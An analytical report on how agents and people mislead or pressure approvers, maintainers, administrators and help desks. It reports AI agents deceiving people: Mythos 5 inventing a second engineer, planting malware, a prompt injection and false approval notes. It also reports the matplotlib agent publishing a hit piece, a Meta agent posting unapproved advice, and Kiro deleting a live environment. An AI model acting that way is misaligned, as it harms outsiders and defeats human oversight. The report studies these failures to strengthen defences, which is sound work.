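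| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

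Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain. The estimated benefit after adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, but with only 20 people using each screen, the true effect could range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Volunteers approved seven out of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, whichever screen they used.

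All the facts came from software that records what the agent does and never uses the agent's own description of it. The source of the facts matters as much as the layout. The AI approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested also did far better when trusted software wrote the description. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead approvers too, so their screen lets people open the evidence behind each statement.

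The better screens take longer to read. At the median times in the table, an approver with 200 requests would need 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the consequence display. The volunteers also rated both detailed screens as much more demanding than the simple one. A company that improves its approval screen without cutting the number of requests may therefore lead more people to switch approval off.

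Real approvers may also do worse than these volunteers, because about half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful. Anthropic's paid testers, who saw only one dangerous command per session, missed most of them, while Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the simplest screen. This comparison is rough because the people, tasks and requests all differed, but Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger once harmful requests are rare.

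Many of these decisions did not need a person. In tests with two small models, Hossain and colleagues also let the recording software block actions directly. Out of 120 attacks, the number in which the agent carried out harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest saving human attention for cases where the software lacks the information to decide.

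YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, reduces the number of decisions in another way. It lets the agent change files freely but keeps the changes separate from the originals until the user reviews and accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user to reject. The system still asks before an agent reads something secret, since nobody can undo a leak. The user still has to review the final changes, but they are in a single list that shows what actually happened to the files.

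### Approvers who believe a false account

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent meant to help them deceives them. The 303 participants worked through scenarios in which an attacker had taken control of the agent. The scenarios came from everyday life and from fields such as health care, software and human resources. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception. In some scenarios, people with expertise in the field were more susceptible than those without it.

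Those participants had little reason to be suspicious, and neither do most approvers, whose requests come from a tool their employer chose. It makes sense that expertise did not protect the participants. An expert can judge whether a payment or a code change is reasonable on the facts given, but if the agent supplies those facts, the expert may reach the wrong conclusion with more confidence.

In experiments of this kind, researchers arrange the deception, but in July 2026 an agent came up with one itself and directed it at people who had not agreed to be in a test.

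### The attack on myNetwork

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took outside the exercise, on the live internet, in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

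Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. These decisions were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent.

The agent made that effort because it wrongly concluded that getting malicious code into myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks, would give it control of a machine in the exercise. It had found myNetwork by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly edit software. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had also seen in the records of the simulated network. The developer had no connection to AISI.

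Anyone can propose a change to a project like myNetwork, but only a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, can approve the change. The agent created a GitHub account under a false identity and proposed a change that looked like a fix for a crash but also contained malware.

According to Reuters (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the malicious change while looking for software projects to help with. He posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It also altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing.

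The agent then created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to post a comment vouching for the code and urging the maintainer to accept it. In *Incident Report*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes extracts from AISI's technical report which show that the agent planned for the comment to look like independent feedback. Its first account then thanked the second for "the independent verification". Since the agent controlled both accounts, the maintainer learned nothing new from the second one.

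Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He then ran the code in his own sandbox and asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks confirmed that the code was malicious. The maintainer agreed and closed the request "for security reasons."

AISI's report says that a human maintainer caught the code, but Reuters and SC Media make clear that a warning from the student, Demir, came first. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is not known whether the maintainer would have refused without that warning. Two accounts had told the maintainer that the code was safe and one stranger had said that it was malware, so a vote would have favored the agent. But anyone could run the code and see what it did, and the agent could not change the result by arguing about it.

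The maintainer also had little to lose by refusing, because the project could do without a crash fix from a stranger. A developer whose own agent is waiting for permission has a reason to say yes, which is to get the task finished. So does a supervisor with an angry customer on the line.

Besides seeking the maintainer's consent, the agent emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented identities, and some of the messages carried malicious downloads. SC Media reports that the agent hoped to obtain login details and accept its own change. It also planted a prompt injection meant for the developer's coding agent and left a false message telling other agents that the change already had approval. Refusing every request on the project's page would not have stopped these attempts to act in the approver's place or through the approver's software.

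None of these attempts succeeded, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone outside the exercise. But it says several came close, because people's vigilance stopped them and no technical barrier would reliably have done so. One suspicious outsider tested the malicious code in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox. If someone had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent would have gained access to that computer instead.

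AISI found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring for such behaviour during the runs and is now adding it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

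### How much the incident shows

AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, which the agents needed to download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse, so the agent did not escape from anything. The maintainer was guarding a software project, not the agent's containment, and the agent did not try to talk AISI's staff into loosening any control. The incident is good evidence that an agent may try to deceive a gatekeeper without being told to. It is weaker evidence about how gatekeepers respond, because it involved one maintainer who had help.

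Errors in the exercise may have contributed. In some runs, AISI gave the agents instructions for an easier version, and they wrongly concluded that they could not finish without going beyond the task. But agents also went out of bounds in runs with the right instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

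Experts disagree about how much of this to blame on the model. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argues that calling an AI rogue obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that agents from several companies have taken unauthorised routes, although the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Both views can be right, because AISI's choices explain how the agent could reach the maintainer but not why it invented a second engineer.

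It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person. Its reasoning treated the setting as real at some points and as part of the exercise at others. To find out more, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the moment just before the agent proposed the malicious change, using simulated websites so that nothing could reach the real internet. They published this work in November as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026).

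During a long task, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, first removing wording that described real people as simulated and then adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from the edited summary. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

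With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm.

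When Mythos 5 did claim that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but real programmers' projects often contain one too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported treating the maintainer as an acceptable target. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* uses the same term for what went wrong.

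These results suggest that an approver may not catch a problem by questioning the agent. The agent may give the right answer to a direct question and then act against it. It may also justify a request with a false belief that it reached through poor reasoning, in which case the approver will find no sign of an intention to deceive. AI reviewers that read an agent's reasoning have the same difficulty. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor would probably have raised no alarm because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

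Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises to see whether other agents would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four. Not all of this involved persuasion. Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 54 of 200 runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 11.

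The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but those models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so they might act differently in other settings. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. This may have made it more willing to attack, though its instructions ruled out the targets whether or not the results were real.

### The matplotlib refusal

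In February 2026, five months before the AISI incident, another agent put a different kind of pressure on a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh. He volunteers on matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run their own AI agents. It proposed a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster.

Shambaugh closed the request. Mossdorf explains in *WTF* that the project had reserved the task for human newcomers, who could learn how to contribute by solving an easy problem, and that the agent's own website said it was an AI. Soon after, the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It accused him of prejudice and complained that the project had accepted his 25% speed improvement but not its own 36% one. It linked to the post under the closed request.

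The post gave Shambaugh no reason to think the decision was wrong, since a faster program didn't matter if the task was for human beginners, but it made the refusal more unpleasant. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Shambaugh calling the post an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The refusal stood, and the agent published an apology a day later.

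Shambaugh had an easier decision than the maintainer of myNetwork because he needed to know only who had submitted the change, and the agent had disclosed that. A company employee might find it harder to hold out, especially if the agent complained to a manager or a customer instead of on a blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that published angry posts after volunteer editors excluded it, so the matplotlib agent's reaction was not unique.

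Maintainers also can't enforce a rule against AI contributions unless they can recognise them. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports on an agent that did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI. Maintainers accepted several of its changes, which it then cited as credentials in emails offering other maintainers paid services. Nothing in the article suggests that the code was harmful. But a record of useful work makes the next request easier to approve, as a human attacker showed with XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool.

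People argued from the start about whether the matplotlib agent had really acted on its own. Willison thought it could have, but pointed out that a person could easily have told it what to do. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published the statement. The operator described the project as a social experiment and claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words. The operator also denied having ordered the attack or having read the post before it appeared. (One line of the statement says "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".)

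Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The main evidence for autonomy is the speed and volume of the agent's work during 59 hours of continuous activity, and the contrast between its writing and the operator's. The main reason for doubt is that nobody can check the operator's statement, because the operator is anonymous and has published no logs. The operator also had an obvious interest in playing down their role.

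The agent's instructions may have made the attack more likely. The file describing its personality included an instruction not to back down or let anyone intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared, so the agent may have written it. Shambaugh noted that the file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training.

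If the operator's account is true, the agent had a person to approve its actions, but that person, the operator, had stopped doing so. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A control that held every blog post until the operator had read it would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack, but the operator might not have stopped it. After learning of the angry reaction, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally and left it running for another six days.

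## Administrators and operators who change the rules

When the shop's supervisor wrongly approves a $1,200 refund, the shop loses $1,200 and the cap doesn't change. If an administrator in the finance department instead raises the cap to $1,500, the next customer with a false story about a $1,200 order gets the money without anyone's approval. The payment system is working correctly because $1,200 is now within the limit, so an alarm that detects broken rules won't go off.

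The damage depends on how long the new rule lasts. Suppose two such customers write each week, each claims $1,000, and the finance department reviews its limits every six months. One bad decision about the cap then costs about $52,000 before the next review, compared with $1,000 for a bad approval.

Administrators have some advantages over approvers. They rarely have to decide whether to change a rule, so they are less likely to stop reading the requests, and they usually have time to ask a colleague. They can also reverse a change, but only if somebody notices that it was wrong, and nobody has a reason to check actions that the new rule allows.

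### One log entry with three possible histories

Suppose the support agent reports that it sent 40 refunds above $100 to the supervisor last month and that the supervisor approved 39 of them. It proposes a cap of $1,500 to save everyone time, and the administrator agrees. There are three ways this could have come about:

- The agent's case is sound. The figures are right, and the shop now sells more expensive goods than it did when it set the cap.
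- The agent is mistaken. It counted requests that customers had withdrawn as approvals.
- The case is deceptive. The agent made up the figures, or an attacker planted them where the agent would read them.

The payment system's log may contain the same entry in all three cases, with the date, the administrator's name, the old limit and the new one. The entry may also link to the agent's report, but the report looks equally reasonable each time. The administrator has to look at the supervisor's own record of approvals to check the figures.

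That check won't show whether a wrong figure was a mistake or a deception. The difference matters when the company decides what to do about the agent, but the cap should stay at $100 either way. Even correct figures don't justify the new cap if the supervisor was approving requests without reading them.

### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

In the XZ Utils case, one or more people, not an AI agent, sought lasting authority over a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan gained partial control of the tool and used that control to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructs the attack from public emails and code records. He dates its beginning to October 2021, when Tan sent the project a first, harmless change.

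Lasse Collin decided who could change XZ Utils. He had designed its file format and maintained the tool as an unpaid hobby. Tan kept sending useful changes. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept them, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the program. Collin apologised for the delay, wrote that he had too little time for the work, and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

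The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy, then cited Collin's illness as a reason to hand over part of the work. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

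Many of the email addresses in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, and Cox thinks somebody probably invented these people to push Collin into giving Tan more control. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) adds that some of the accounts had encryption keys created within days of their first message. This suggests the identities were fake, though a user can also create a new key for an old account. The effect of the pressure is less clear. Collin had suggested a bigger role for Tan before Kumar first called for a new maintainer, and Tan's work was a good reason to consider it.

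Tan's authority grew in small steps, so Collin never had to decide whether to give a stranger a way into millions of computers. In October 2022 Tan joined the project's group on GitHub, which gave no special access but was necessary for getting it later. In November Collin arranged for bug reports to go to both of them. By 30 December Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time. Two days later, Tan changed the settings of a Google service that automatically tests the software, so that its warnings went to Tan.

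Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, almost 14 months after first adding code directly. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine without logging in. The project's rules allowed Tan to publish the release that contained it. Tan then asked a developer of Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, to include the new release. Unknown accounts asked Debian, another version of Linux, to do the same. Debian adopted the latest release two days after one of these requests. The authority Tan had won from Collin made the requests look like routine updates.

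Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, discovered the backdoor while investigating something else. Remote logins on test machines were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund writes that he first suspected Debian's copy of the program but then found that the problem came from XZ Utils itself. By then the affected versions had spread mostly to test editions of Linux. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) calls the discovery pretty much accidental and argues that similar operations have probably succeeded elsewhere.

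Collin really was falling behind, so the argument for a second maintainer would have held up if he had checked it. The deception was about who was asking and why. He had Tan's record of good work and what looked like independent opinions from several users, but no practical way to find out who Tan or the users were. The Mythos 5 agent tried the same trick on the maintainer of myNetwork when it invented a second engineer to vouch for its code.

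Limiting what any maintainer could publish would have helped more than judging Tan's character better. Collin (2024) explains that the malicious files in the project's public source code were harmless without trigger code that was only in the release packages Tan prepared, so anyone who built the program from the public source would have got a version without a working backdoor. Arch Linux, another version of the operating system, switched to building from the source on the day of the discovery. Tan could have put the trigger in the public source as well, but other programmers would have been more likely to see it there.

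Collin had also never given Tan access to the project's main website or to the copy of the code stored there. When GitHub suspended both men's accounts after the discovery, Collin could still publish on that website.

The attacker's identity was still unknown in July 2026, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026). Schneier thought the attack's sophistication pointed to a government. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that it could have been a state, a hacking group, a lone developer or some combination, and that the pushy accounts might even have been a coincidence.

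GitHub now lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from people they have already added to a project. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that this helps with floods of poor submissions but not with misplaced trust. Tan would have passed this filter once Collin added Tan's account to the project.

### Advice from an agent at Meta

Tan worked for years to get authority. At Meta in March 2026, an agent's words led to a change in who could read internal data, although the agent had not asked for anything.

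An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used one of the company's own agents to analyse it. The agent then posted a reply there without the engineer's permission, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which summarises a report by The Information. The employee who asked the question followed the advice, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). The advice was wrong, and for about two hours, engineers without the necessary permission could reach sensitive data about the company and its users. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

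Meta disputes that the agent was out of control. A spokesperson quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." A notice identified the reply as coming from a bot, and the employee's answer in the thread showed that they knew this. The spokesperson said the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or checked it some other way. Meta also said nobody had misused any user data. An employee told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse, so the advice may not fully explain it.

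Meta's description is probably fair to the agent, but it is not very reassuring about the controls. The agent did not need permission to widen access to the data, because someone who had that permission read its reply and made the change. Limiting the agent's own access to the data would have made no difference. If Meta had held the reply until the first engineer approved it, that engineer could have stopped it, but only by spotting the error. Having a second person review the access change, or testing afterwards who could open the data, would have been more likely to catch the problem.

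The agent in this incident was mistaken, with no sign that it was deceptive. The extra access went to Meta's engineers, and the agent gained nothing from it. The incident is good evidence that someone who can change access may act on an agent's advice even when the advice is clearly labeled as the agent's.

### The AWS outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at AWS. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to four unnamed people, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Such a change normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it in this case.

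Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* blames a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that AWS had set up wrongly. The incident affected only a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Neither account makes clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had told Kiro to stop asking. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention, which suggests that it wasn't asking.

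Amazon and the newspaper's sources also disagree about a second outage. The sources described at least two outages. Amazon first said that user error had caused both and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A day after the article appeared, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements could both be true if the second incident happened in another part of the company, but employees had called both incidents AWS outages.

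Amazon and its employees disagree over blame, but both describe an agent with more access than the job needed. Nothing public indicates that Kiro asked or argued for this access. The agent used permissions the operator already had. Allowing it to repair the system but not delete it would have prevented the outage, and having a second engineer read the plan first might have done so too. Amazon has since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems.

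### What an agent adds to an ordinary failure

Amazon says that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem, and that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made this error but points out that an agent did. Amazon's defence can be extended to all three cases. Companies gave people too much access, and employees followed bad advice, long before agents existed, and the attacker in the XZ case gained partial control of a project by helping an overworked volunteer. On this view, all three cases are ordinary management failures with ordinary remedies, and have no special connection to language.

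The objection is convincing for AWS, because an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system by hand, and there is no evidence that anything Kiro wrote changed anyone's mind. It is less convincing for Meta, where the agent contributed only a piece of writing, although a colleague's wrong answer could have had the same result. The XZ case supports half of the objection. The attack did not depend on AI, but until Tan had access, it consisted of useful code and of emails that pressed for a change in who controlled the project.

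The usual remedy is to have a second person review the change, and this works best when that person has their own source of information. A request to change a rule typically includes a justification, the proposed change and a risk assessment. An agent can write all three, whereas in a large company each may come from a different person.

Suppose an agent needs to save its reports in one folder, but misreads an error message and concludes that it needs to write to the whole storage system. Its justification describes that need, its proposed change grants the access, and its risk assessment rates the change as low-risk because the access is necessary. An administrator who compares the three documents will find that they agree, but only because they all contain the same misreading. If three people had written them, and each had an independent one in ten chance of making that mistake, all three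 would make it one time in a thousand. A single agent with the same error rate would make it in all three documents one time in ten. Colleagues share assumptions, so having three authors reduces the risk by less than this, but still reduces it.

A second administrator adds little protection if both read the same documents, as in the database example. Agreement between documents can also make a deception more convincing. Collin heard from several people who seemed to have reached the same view separately. An administrator who receives a justification, a change and a risk assessment from one agent may get a similar impression, even if no one has invented a false identity.

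An agent also needs less time to apply this kind of pressure. The XZ attacker or attackers spent more than two years on a single project, while the Mythos 5 agent made its attempt during one test.

Information Age reports that in a survey of 2,000 decision-makers who use AI, 90% of organisations were pressing their IT staff to relax security controls so that agents could work unimpeded. Delinea, which ran the survey, sells software for managing this kind of access, so the figure may be too high. This pressure comes from people, but an agent that asks for wider permissions in such a company is asking for something managers already want. Information Age also reports that companies are giving some agents the right to create and change access permissions. Premise 3 fails for such an agent, because it can make the change itself and may not need to persuade an administrator.

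None of these incidents, including the attack on myNetwork, shows an agent deliberately talking an administrator into loosening the agent's own limits. A successful attempt could be hard to recognise, because it would be logged as an authorised change by an authorised administrator. The emails that pressed Collin to share control were on a public mailing list for nearly two years before slow logins gave anyone a reason to reread them.

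## Support desks and account recovery

An administrator who never agrees to a bad change can still lose a phone. If logging in requires a code from that phone, the administrator is locked out until somebody restores access. In a large company, this is usually the job of a support channel, a help desk or chat service that can restore access or change account details. Anyone the support channel mistakes for the administrator gets the administrator's powers, including the ability to change an agent's limits.

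A company can delay the problem by issuing spare credentials, such as a second security key or a sheet of backup codes, but people lose those too, sometimes along with the originals. Eventually someone contacts the desk with no credential the login system recognises and can only explain who they are and what went wrong. The company must then either lock that person out permanently or act on the explanation, and an employer will usually act on it because it needs its staff to work.

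An account is therefore no safer than its recovery check. Suppose an attacker has one chance in a million of defeating the login and one in fifty of getting the desk to reset it. The attacker will call the desk, and buying better security keys that cut the first chance to one in a billion won't change the second. The weakest route also determined the level of protection in the database example, but almost every account has a recovery route.

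The desk's daily experience also encourages leniency. Say it handles 2,000 reset requests a month and one comes from an impostor. A worker who approved every request without checking would be right 1,999 times and might never hear about the one mistake. Strict checks would keep some honest colleagues from their work, and the worker would certainly hear about that. The agents Doug and Mira were this strict, and would have turned away their real owner too.

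### The Clorox calls

In August 2023, criminals broke into the network of Clorox, which makes cleaning products. Cognizant, a large outsourcing company, had by then run Clorox's help desk for about ten years. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court in July 2025. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint in detail.

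According to Clorox, somebody posing as an employee phoned the support desk on 11 August and asked for a new password. The worker asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the worker reset both. The caller then reported trouble with the second factor, the extra proof required after the password, and the worker reset that too. Two more calls that day led to two more resets, and the desk also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

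The intruder used this account to find one that belonged to someone in IT security. In two more calls, the intruder got the desk to reset that person's second factor, and the account gave the intruder privileged access to Clorox's network. Nothing in the complaint suggests that either employee agreed to any of this. This is theft in Snyder's sense, and the intruder needed help only from the desk.

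Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it had to take nearly all its systems offline, stop manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million. Repairs accounted for about $49 million, and Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* reports that the complaint attributes the rest to products Clorox could not ship. Clorox has recovered $100 million from insurance.

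Only part of this is established. Clorox told federal regulators in 2023 that a cyberattack had disrupted its business, and both companies agree that Cognizant ran the desk. The account of the calls comes from Clorox, which included partial transcripts in its complaint and says that recordings exist. Clorox also blames the criminal group Scattered Spider, though no group has claimed the attack. Cognizant replied that it was hired for a "narrow scope" of help desk services, performed them reasonably, and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's security system "inept". The Cognizant statements quoted in The Record and Insurance Journal do not mention the calls.

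In March 2026 a judge dismissed one claim, intentional misrepresentation, and let most of the suit proceed, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists three other claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and gross negligence. The ruling lets Clorox try to prove its allegations but does not establish that they are true.

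If Clorox's claims are true, the desk had rules that it did not follow. From January 2023, workers were supposed to use MyID, Clorox's own tool for verifying people and resetting passwords. If MyID was unavailable, they were supposed to ask for the name of the caller's manager and the account's username. After a reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox says the workers did the resets without taking any of these steps, even though its service desk manager met weekly with Cognizant's managers about the rules.

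Clorox's procedure was in effect an instruction to workers, who, like a model, may or may not follow instructions. If the reset function had required a confirmation from MyID, a worker could not have skipped the check, even to be helpful. OpenAI's comparison of an agent with a customer service worker supports the same conclusion.

The fallback questions would have been much easier to get past than MyID, because many colleagues know an employee's username and manager, and outsiders can often find them out. The alert emails could not have prevented the first reset, but they might have shortened the attack. The manager's email was more useful than the employee's, because an intruder who has taken over an employee's account may also be reading their mail.

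How much persuasion took place is debatable. Clorox insists in its complaint that Cognizant, its contractor, "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". That description suits Clorox, because an easier trick makes Cognizant look worse. In one transcript the caller mentions having no password to connect with, and the worker immediately offers to provide one. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist with no part in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts, but that if the caller only had to ask, this was negligence and not social engineering. The caller did lie about who was calling, but the lie needed very little skill.

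### Callers who know the answers

In Clorox's account the desk skipped its check. Other desks have carried out their checks and let the impostor in anyway.

*Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and partner agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK, describes a group that steals data for extortion and targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Many of its entries concern criminals who call employees while posing as IT staff. A July 2025 update added calls in which criminals pose as employees and get the help desk to reset a password and move the second factor to a device the criminals control. The group prepares for these calls by gathering personal details from social media, leaked databases and commercial services, and it uses earlier calls to learn what the desk will ask.

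The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER* (2025) reports that callers who had prepared in this way answered the desk's verification questions correctly in almost all the 2025 incidents observed. The desks were therefore asking questions, but the questions did not keep these callers out. The report does not give the number of incidents. It also does not show how often such calls succeed, because calls that failed on wrong answers would probably not have been recorded as incidents.

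A correct answer proves that the caller knows a fact. It is evidence of identity only to the extent that the real employee is more likely to know the fact than an impostor is:

odds that the caller is genuine after a correct answer = odds before × (chance that the employee answers correctly ÷ chance that an impostor does)

Suppose 99 callers in 100 are genuine and employees answer a security question correctly 90% of the time. If impostors have to guess and are right 5% of the time, a correct answer raises the odds that the caller is genuine from 99 to 1 to about 1,780 to 1. If impostors have looked up the answer and get it right 95% of the time, the odds fall slightly, to 94 to 1. The desk would then learn nothing useful by asking, and most of the callers it turned away would be employees who had forgotten the answer.

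Harder questions do not solve this problem for long. A fact obscure enough to stop a well-prepared stranger is often one the employee has forgotten, and a date of birth, unlike a password, can't be changed after it leaks. The desk checks the answer against a record, which the hospital did not do with its "purpose" field. But the record confirms only that the answer is correct, and the desk still takes the caller's word for who is speaking.

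The advisory recommends second factors that criminals cannot capture with a fake login page, but these don't protect an account if the support desk moves its second factor to an impostor's phone. The impostor can then log in, and the employee is locked out. The FBI and CISA also recommend training staff to resist deceptive calls and watching for risky logins, but their list of measures doesn't cover how a desk should identify a caller. For that, the update links to advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

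The NCSC's *Incidents impacting retailers* recommends, among other measures, reviewing how help desks reset passwords and authenticate staff. The NCSC wrote this advice after attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods in 2025, according to the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*. The help desk review is important because a company could follow the rest of the advice and its help desk could still give logins to well-informed strangers.

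### Meta's support assistant

Instagram users have long found it hard to reach a human who can restore an account. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog describing weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta, which owns Instagram, introduced an AI support assistant that could handle common recovery requests in a chat, including password resets.

From about 17 April 2026, people used the assistant to get into accounts that weren't theirs. An attacker named an account and gave a new email address, and the system sent the password reset to that address. Instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May. That weekend, pro-Iranian messages appeared on the Obama White House's old account and on that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta discovered the flaw and switched the tool off on 31 May, more than six weeks after the first misuse.

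The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company's counts are upper bounds, although This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* calls the Maine notice's total a minimum. The counts cover users without a second factor whose password somebody reset through the tool and whose account an intruder probably entered. Some of those people may have recovered their own accounts, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* also notes.

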